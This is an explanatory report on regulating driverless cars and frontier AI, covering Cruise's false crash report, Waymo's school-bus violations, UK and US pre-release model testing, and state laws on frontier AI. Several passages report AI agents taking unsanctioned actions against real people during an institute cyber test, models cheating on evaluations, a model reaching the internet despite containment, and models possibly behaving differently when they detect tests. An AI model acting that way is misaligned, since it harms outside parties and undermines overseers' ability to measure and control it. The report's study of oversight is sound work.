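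That afternoon the video played properly for San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department. The officials noticed that the car had moved again, asked to see the video several times and questioned Cruise about it. They understood what had happened within a day of the crash, but they had no power over Cruise's permits. The DMV, which did, learned of the dragging later from another government agency.

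### Which authority could do what

| Authority | Powers | Action against Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Issues permits to test and run driverless cars, and can suspend them at once | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
| CPUC | Authorises passenger services and can impose penalties | Settled for $112,500 |
| NHTSA | Collects crash reports, investigates defects, oversees recalls and seeks civil penalties, nationwide | Opened a defect investigation, oversaw a recall of 950 driving systems and settled for $1.5 million |
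| Federal prosecutors | Bring criminal charges | Settled for a $500,000 fine and three years of conditions |

The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) pointed out that the two state agencies have overlapping jurisdiction. Less than eight weeks before the crash, the CPUC's *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC’s Expanded Service* (2023) had allowed Cruise to expand its driverless taxi service. The city had asked the commission to impose safety requirements before any expansion.

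The DMV said it suspended Cruise because the cars might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved and because the company had misrepresented safety information. The agency acted 22 days after the crash, and until then Cruise could keep running cars with the same fault. NHTSA had received the full video on the first afternoon, so the DMV could have seen it that day if the two agencies had routinely shared crash evidence.

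The suspension hurt Cruise far more than the financial penalties. The penalties came to about $2.1 million, including a CPUC fine of $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). After losing its permits, Cruise stopped driverless operations in every city and cut 24% of its staff. GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

Accounts still differ on whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. But in November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

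Neither account is conclusive. The law firm worked for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), a commentator at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that the firm's report left out GM's internal discussions altogether. Cruise's admission was part of a deal that avoided a trial, so no court tested the evidence. In both accounts, however, Cruise's written report was incomplete, and a regulator needs a complete report whatever the motive for an omission.

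### From a crash report to a recall

Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. NHTSA does not approve vehicles before they go on sale, but it looks for defects afterwards. Since June 2021, its Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. At the time of the Cruise crash, companies had one day to file a first report and had to update it on the tenth day.

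NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025. Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework* explains that companies now have five days to report a crash instead of one. The trade group ASA notes that they no longer need to report crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, and FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) adds that only one company has to report each crash. The events that require a report include a death, a trip to hospital and an airbag deployment, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, which covers a 2026 notice from the agency. NHTSA took comments on the notice until 25 June 2026.

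A company with five days to report has more time to establish the facts, but the warning comes later. The change would not have solved the problem in the Cruise case, because employees already knew about the dragging when the company filed its report after one day.

If reports or complaints suggest a defect, NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation. It can close the case or move on to an engineering analysis, which may lead to a recall. Companies often file a recall themselves before that point. Cruise did so on 2 November 2023, 17 days after NHTSA opened an evaluation of this crash and three other incidents involving pedestrians.

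A recall of a driverless car usually means a software update, which may not require a visit to a garage. Cruise said that its update would have kept the car still after the collision, and promised to install it before any driverless car returned to the road. Updates can reach a whole fleet quickly, so a faulty one can affect every car at once.

NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 required much more information from Cruise for at least two years. Every 90 days the company had to report:

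- how far its cars had driven in each postal district, and in which mode
- every significant software update
- known traffic violations, including those for which the police had issued no ticket
- its own safety benchmarks, including any that would make it reduce operations.

These reports would cover software changes as well as failures, but NHTSA demanded them from one company after a scandal. The standing order, which covers the whole industry, is mainly about crashes. A driverless car can break an important traffic law many times without crashing, as Waymo's cars did.

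### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove past it. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its robotaxis*, Waymo reported no collisions from this fault, so crash reports would not have revealed it.

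People outside Waymo revealed its cars' traffic violations. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a stopped bus. Schools in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta reported six, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*.

Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the affected cars on 17 November 2025. It filed the formal recall on 10 December, when it already considered the repair complete. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*).

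The repair did not end the violations. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the defect. It covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of those that Waymo owns. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's statement that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA will examine what caused the incidents and whether the remedy was adequate, but it has not yet reached a conclusion on either.

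The update may have reduced violations even though most of them came after it. If there were 20 in the three months before the update and 30 in the twelve months after, for example, the monthly rate would have fallen from nearly seven to 2.5. The number of cars and the number of people watching for violations may also have changed. NHTSA has not published its total, so readers cannot calculate the rate.

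Waymo replies that it has received no school bus citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but a citation requires a camera or a witness, and school buses run much less in the summer. A better measure would be the share of all encounters with stopped school buses in which the Waymo car waited. By the rule of three, about 300 encounters without a violation would put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. At a 1% failure rate, a fleet that met 1,000 stopped buses a week would still pass about ten of them illegally.

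Waymo's own cameras and logs should contain most of this information. NHTSA could ask for it after any safety update, along with a count of violations from before the update as a baseline. California's CPUC now requires trip-level reports on citations and stuck cars as well as collisions (Shepardson, 2024, *California agency boosts reporting requirements for autonomous vehicle incidents*). A similar national rule would have covered any citations in Atlanta and Austin, but not violations that only the schools had recorded.

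### How many miles would show that the cars are safe

Deaths on the road are rare relative to the distance people drive, so even a large test of driverless cars provides little evidence about their death rate. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, calculated how far the cars would have to travel without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. They used the American rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the distance is 3 divided by the death rate per mile, or about 275 million miles.

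A company whose cars drove that far without a death could say with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than the human one. Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, which would take 12.5 years. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Less severe events need far less driving:

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one that would show a rate no worse than the human one |
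|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million |

Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much more driving. If their true death rate were 20% lower than people's, it would take about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Quinn Emanuel reports that Cruise had driven over five million miles before the October crash, its first to injure a pedestrian. Even with no deaths over that distance, the true death rate could have been as high as 60 per 100 million miles, 55 times the average for human drivers. Cruise's record therefore could not have shown that its cars' death rate was as low as that of human drivers.

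Waymo has driven much further. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared its crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimated human rates in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo later reported on its website 91% fewer serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles, up to September 2025.

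These differences are large, and the cars have driven far enough for the injury results to be taken seriously. But Waymo employees carried out the comparison, and they had to estimate how many crashes human drivers never report to the police. There were also so few serious crashes that the margin of error is wide. The distance is still too short to compare deaths, since human drivers at the 2013 rate would have caused only about 1.4 over 127 million miles.

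The total also combines many versions of the software. A fleet of 2,895 cars, the number in NHTSA's query, would need a little over five months of nonstop driving to cover 275 million miles. Waymo would probably update the software several times in that period, so the evidence would never come only from the version on the road. A good average can also mask a new fault. If Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses, its crash figures could stay excellent until a car hit a child.

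### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for a national system to approve and supervise self-driving vehicles. The government must authorise a vehicle as self-driving before anyone may use it as such. A named company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is then responsible for how it drives. If no one in the vehicle is responsible for the driving, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey. Once vehicles are in use, the government can demand information, require corrective action, fine the companies, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

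The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to give false safety information or to withhold it in certain cases, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. In Britain, a company in Cruise's position would therefore deal with one national authority that could both demand the video and take the cars off the road. Inspectors with their own legal powers could also investigate the crash without having to find anyone at fault.

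The Act requires safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. A company could comfortably beat the American averages, which include drunk, tired and reckless drivers, and still fall short of this standard. The government's draft Statement of Safety Principles will guide both authorisation and later monitoring, as ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) explains. The draft covers, among other things, compliance with traffic rules and the protection of vulnerable road users, so repeated violations at school buses would count even if nobody was hurt.

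Most of this system has yet to operate. The government was still working on the safety principles in September 2026 and had planned to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. It opened a separate permit scheme for driverless passenger services early, in May 2026, but no company had used it by September. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that the British company Wayve runs its cars with Uber under ordinary private hire licences, which require a human driver.

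A driverless service that resembles a taxi also needs the consent of the local licensing body, which in London is Transport for London. San Francisco's officials had no such veto over Cruise in 2023. In October the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) considered what consent should depend on, including road danger, congestion, accessibility and how the cars behave around emergency services.

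## Government testing before release in the United States and the United Kingdom

In Britain and the United States, a government institute can normally test a frontier model before release only if the developer agrees to provide it. Neither British law nor US federal law requires government approval before a frontier model is released, whereas Britain's Automated Vehicles Act will require it before a self-driving car goes into service.

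The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for most of 2026.

### How the UK institute tests a model

Each test by the AI Security Institute (AISI) depends on a voluntary agreement. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, explains what the institute needs from a developer and what it does next.

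AISI asks for two versions of the model, the one the public will use and one without the training to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to switch safeguards on and off and to retrain the model for particular tasks. It wants the developer's own testers to talk to its staff before and during the work and share their results. AISI seeks guarantees that the developer will not log its queries, since a company that had the test questions could train a model to pass. To protect the developer's secrets, AISI gives each company and each exercise a code name and limits information to named groups of staff.

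The institute designs its tests before the model arrives. Staff write down the method, the scoring and the kind of claims the report will make, and research directors and outside advisers comment on the plan. Planning ahead saves time when a release is close and makes it harder to change the pass mark after seeing the score.

AISI chooses its tests by mapping the steps by which a model could contribute to serious harm. In tests of misuse by novices, the prompts should read as if a novice had written them. In 2024 the institute focused on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, on models that act with little supervision, on effects such as manipulation, and on the strength of safeguards. It compares each result with how people or other models perform.

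Testing has three tiers, and a worrying result in one tier triggers the next.

| Tier | Methods | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (light) | Automated questions and tasks across many areas, often with another model as the grader | A few days, or 1 to 2 weeks with checks and a report |
| 2 (standard) | Custom work to bring out the model's full ability, new attacks on its safeguards, some expert testing | 1 to 2 weeks |
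| 3 (elevated) | Full testing by specialists, and sometimes studies of whether people do a task better with the model than without it | Several weeks |

AISI described these tiers as an ideal it was still working towards. The first tier is the weak point, because a dangerous model it misses never reaches the later ones. If the automated tests missed one dangerous model in five, the whole procedure would miss at least 20% of dangerous models, however good the experts were. AISI treats the real size of this problem as an open question. If "several weeks" means three, a model would need at least five weeks to go through all three tiers in turn. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was barely enough for the first tier.

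AISI aims to report its results to the developer before release, so that the company can strengthen weak safeguards. It also uses the findings in its everyday contact with companies, national security partners and other governments, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. But AISI cannot order a developer to fix a vulnerability or delay a launch. It also does not certify models as safe, because it considers the science too young.

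The institute tests some models again after release. It has said that a new test would ideally follow a major update, the addition of a tool such as web search, or an outside discovery that improves performance without changing the model itself. For example, better software written by outsiders improved the performance of GPT-4 Turbo.

### An evaluation of open-weight models

In July 2026 AISI published a comparison of closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. On cyber tasks, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months.

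The result limits what a test before release can achieve. If AISI finds a weakness in a closed model's safeguards and the developer fixes it, attackers may have to wait only 4 to 7 months for an open-weight model of similar ability, which nobody can recall. The delay still helps defenders, who can use it to repair their own systems.

Tests also go out of date quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. The institute has since reported that the usual cap on computing power in a test changes the ability it measures. A tight cap can make a model look weaker than it is. The institute also reported that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, and undetected cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is.

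### The American arrangement in 2026

NIST, CAISI's parent, had earlier signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for publishing the results or cover every frontier developer.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the leading technical role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency. The order directed officials to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability within 60 days. The NSA's director then consults other officials and decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier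 Models* (2026), a developer may ask whether its model qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

The order expressly rules out using this scheme as authority for compulsory licensing or approval. It also deals only with cybersecurity, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service warned that developers might decline to take part, that the definition might be too narrow and that the review might be too short. Running all three of AISI's tiers one after another would take more than 30 days.

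The scheme was less voluntary than the text of the order suggests, because developers who had seen a competitor's models taken off the market had a good reason to volunteer. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that in June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by imposing export controls, then worked with the company on security before the models returned. Officials also worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

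The order required a framework for these reviews by 1 August. Three days later, companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic went to Washington to discuss a draft. The White House had no plans to publish it, and only companies that might take part would know the details.

The next step was public but even less binding. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a two-page accord, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should:

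- monitor the models' abilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- have an internal team check that these controls work
- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them
- give an independent committee of the board the job of overseeing all this and seeing that problems are fixed.

The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. His position then shifted a little. On 9 October, his new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

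Also on 29 September, Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a weak institution. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A director hired in April lost the job within days, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. The centre also abruptly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. In August, Congress began asking why. The story does not identify who decided to stop publishing them.

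Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the government recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could be softened to suit the administration or the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both are possible, but because the centre no longer publishes its reports, outsiders would have no way to tell if findings were softened.

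### Secrecy

Evaluators have good reasons to keep some information secret. techUK (2024), a British trade association, reported that AISI would not disclose its detailed results or methods, to prevent manipulation. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model on them. AISI adds that realistic tests often draw on sensitive information about attackers and ways of causing harm. A full report of a successful attack on a model's safeguards could show others how to repeat it. Developers also have trade secrets and might stop cooperating if a government leaked them.

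These reasons apply much more to the contents of tests than to the rules for using them, such as which kinds of model the government reviews, how long each review can take and what happens after a bad result. Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. It is unclear whether the White House kept its framework private for security reasons or to avoid outside comment. AISI has published its procedure, its tiers and many of its findings but kept its questions secret, which suggests that a government can explain how it tests without ruining the tests.

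Secrecy also carries a security risk. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal systems would concentrate sensitive details about models and cyber threats, which would make those systems a target.

### The UK institute's incident of July 2026

Governments can also cause harm while testing. In July 2026, AI agents in an AISI cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters so it could measure the most the models could do. Unlike those in OpenAI's July incident, these agents did not have to break out of anything to reach the internet.

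The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a single challenge with seven models. It gives enough detail to break down the results by model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one run in five, but this is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity and some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind. The other five models did not misbehave, but this is also weak evidence of how they would behave in general. With about nine runs each, a model that misbehaves in 28% of runs would still have a 5% chance of misbehaving in none of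 them.

The behaviour began on 25 July, but the institute's general security monitoring did not detect it until the morning of 28 July, when it flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began to review the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, they had declared an incident, stopped all related tests and isolated the machines. The monitoring could spot unusual network traffic, but the institute had no system to watch the agents' actions as they happened.

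AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admitted that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

The institute notified the affected platform and other parties before it published its account in early August, about a week after the discovery. It also released a technical report, which is 35 pages long according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that "relying on detection alone after the fact" will not be enough (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

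The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber tests and made three changes with help from the NCSC, as described in its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and revised how it designs tests and test environments. By 1 October, it was able to resume most of its evaluations. It had also promised to search its past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed.

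In late September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had taken unsanctioned hostile action in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Hostile action in a simulation cannot hurt outsiders the way real action can, but a model that recognises the simulation may behave differently than it would in real use.

### Who oversees the testers

AISI discovered the incident, investigated it, decided what to publish and chose when to resume, much as OpenAI did with its own pauses. The NCSC, which helped AISI, is part of the same government. AISI said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, which METR would again do by invitation, but the two had not yet agreed on the scope when AISI published its account.

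A reporting duty that applied only to developers would not have covered this incident. The danger came from running powerful models with weakened safeguards and an open connection, and it would have been the same whoever ran them. A rule based on those conditions would apply equally to government testers and companies.

In the United States, the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that nobody outside the agency has the access and expertise to catch its mistakes. The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. The federation also wants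 NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because the order contains none. Without them, a company denied early access cannot tell whether the decision was fair.

The extra assessment would take time, although the centres already have the secure buildings and staff it requires. The proposed assessors would be independent of Anthropic and OpenAI, but less independent of the NSA, whose work they would be checking. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and the assessors already work under contract to that department.

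### How companies kept their 2023 promises

The September accord resembles the eight voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023, under President Biden. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on how well their publicly disclosed behaviour matched those commitments. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%.

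The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

These scores measure what companies disclose, and companies can have good reasons to keep security details private. But the public cannot tell whether a company that stays silent is being careful. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each promise in a form that others can verify.

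The 2026 accord improves on that record in one respect, by calling for an outside auditor. But the administration has not said how it will monitor whether companies comply, according to ABC News. The evidence from 2023 suggests that companies will keep some of their promises, unevenly, and that the gaps will be largest where outsiders can see least. According to the accord, its measures might eventually become law.

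### The dispute over compulsory testing

A US request in September showed how easily voluntary access can be interrupted. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. An American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 to a group of US organisations without giving it to AISI. The administration reversed its request in October, 17 days after the news broke.

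Britain's House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants legal requirements to replace voluntary cooperation on AI safety. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework. These include no legal power to obtain models, no independent checks on safety claims, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a release. The committee argues that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

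In an interview on 6 December, the UK business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), the reasoning was that the United States and China dominate frontier development, so a British law imposed alone might cut the country off from their technology. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*, notes that the interview followed a week of warnings about AI from the prime minister and MI6, the foreign intelligence service.

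The risk Reynolds describes is real. A developer that disliked the tests could sell elsewhere first, leaving British hospitals, banks and security teams with older models. But the September episode weakens the argument, because AISI lost access without any such law. A law would not have forced an American company to defy the White House, but it could have made testing a condition of sale in Britain. The 17 days would then have meant a later launch there instead of a launch without a test. Whether such a condition is worthwhile depends on how much the test would find and how much the developer wants British customers.

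The government's position is also less clear than the interview suggests. On 13 October, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported plans to change legislation and create a new incident response to AI threats. An opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), reports that the government also proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that month. Smith describes the clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The government could have the power to test when there is cause for concern and still reject a compulsory test for every model, though companies may find this discretion harder to plan for than a fixed rule.

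The AI Security Institute (AISI) has not asked for compulsory testing. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, its paper of 12 October 2026, says that AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. AISI plans to work with them on best practice that could later inform formal standards, as part of a commitment the prime minister made at the United Nations in September. It has practical reasons for caution, since companies might be less willing to share unreleased models and discuss their weaknesses with a tester that also made the rules. Standards may also be more workable if developers help to write them, but developers will then have a say in how demanding those standards are.

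The post also warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A compulsory test just before release would come too late for incidents like OpenAI's in July. The committee lists weak controls on training, containment and internal use as a separate gap, and closing it would require powers that apply long before a company has a product to sell.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest AISI should rely less on early access to models. The institute could help build up British testing companies, whose work the UK Accreditation Service would certify against requirements AISI had helped set. AISI already provides Inspect, free testing software that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use. More qualified testers would ease the shortage of staff and time, but they would also need access to the models, which they would have to ask for under current law.

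## State laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have imposed legal duties on frontier AI developers, while the UK and US federal governments still rely mainly on voluntary agreements. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws require developers to publish how they manage the worst risks, follow what they have published, and report certain incidents. None requires a government test or approval before a release.

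California had earlier considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) lists prohibitions on deployment, compulsory audits and a dedicated regulatory board among that bill's provisions. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose report became the basis for SB 53. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls SB 53's approach "very light-touch".

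### What the three laws require

The three states' laws are closely related. New York's final version dates from 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* explains that this version moved closer to California's law, partly by defining large developers by their revenue instead of their computing power. Illinois used the same template and added audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

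All three laws deal with catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

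A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

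| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Same as California |
| What large developers must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new or substantially modified model | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same as California, plus a yearly audit report; framework and audits start in 2028 |
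| Reportable incident | The four forms above | Same | Same |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours after the company has reason to believe it |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Receiving body | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
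| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

If nobody is killed or injured, an incident counts only if it causes more than $1 billion of property damage or if a model deceives its developer in the way described above. For example, a runaway model that did $900 million of damage to computer systems without injuring anyone would probably not qualify unless it had also deceived its developer.

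The difference in deadlines could determine whether a company must report an incident before it resumes training. OpenAI's monitor caught a model reaching the internet on 20 September 2026, and the company resumed training on 1 October. If that event had met the definition, New York's deadline would have fallen around 23 September, during the pause, and California's on 5 October, after training had resumed.

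The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer just above the revenue threshold takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. The penalty clauses cover only large developers. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but none of the three laws sets a fine if they don't.

New York and Illinois will also keep a register. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement that names its owners and contacts. This requirement resembles a licence, but the specific penalty for ignoring it is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. California's power to suspend Cruise's permits affected the company far more than the state's fines did, and these laws contain no comparable power over AI models.

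### How "trust but verify" works

SB 53's design came from Newsom's expert group. In July 2025, Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* tied the bill to the group's "trust, but verify" approach. Under this approach, the state lets companies decide how to manage the risks, then holds them to those decisions.

A large developer begins by writing a safety framework, which must cover ten topics, including how the company sets danger thresholds, when it adds safeguards, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it responds to incidents. The company chooses what the framework says on each topic, so it could set very high thresholds and still comply with the law.

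The company then publishes the framework on its website and reviews it at least once a year. It may change the framework, even to weaken its rules, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of any material change.

With each new or substantially modified model, the company publishes summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can publish these on the day of the release, so outsiders have no time to object beforehand. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

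The attorney general can sue a large developer that departs from its own framework, fails to publish or report what the law requires, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. This makes voluntary commitments enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to word them vaguely, as in the "may consider" wording that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks. New York's requirement for detail should help, especially as its new office can make further rules on reporting.

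SB 53 gives no agency a right to inspect a model or order a test, so California depends heavily on people inside a company to reveal that it has broken a promise. The law forbids retaliation against staff responsible for assessing or managing these risks who report a specific and substantial danger or a violation. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the company's response. Illinois has similar protections, but New York's Act has no such section.

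From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) describes this requirement as having no counterpart in California or New York. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. METR had no such right at Anthropic, which cancelled one of the planned checks.

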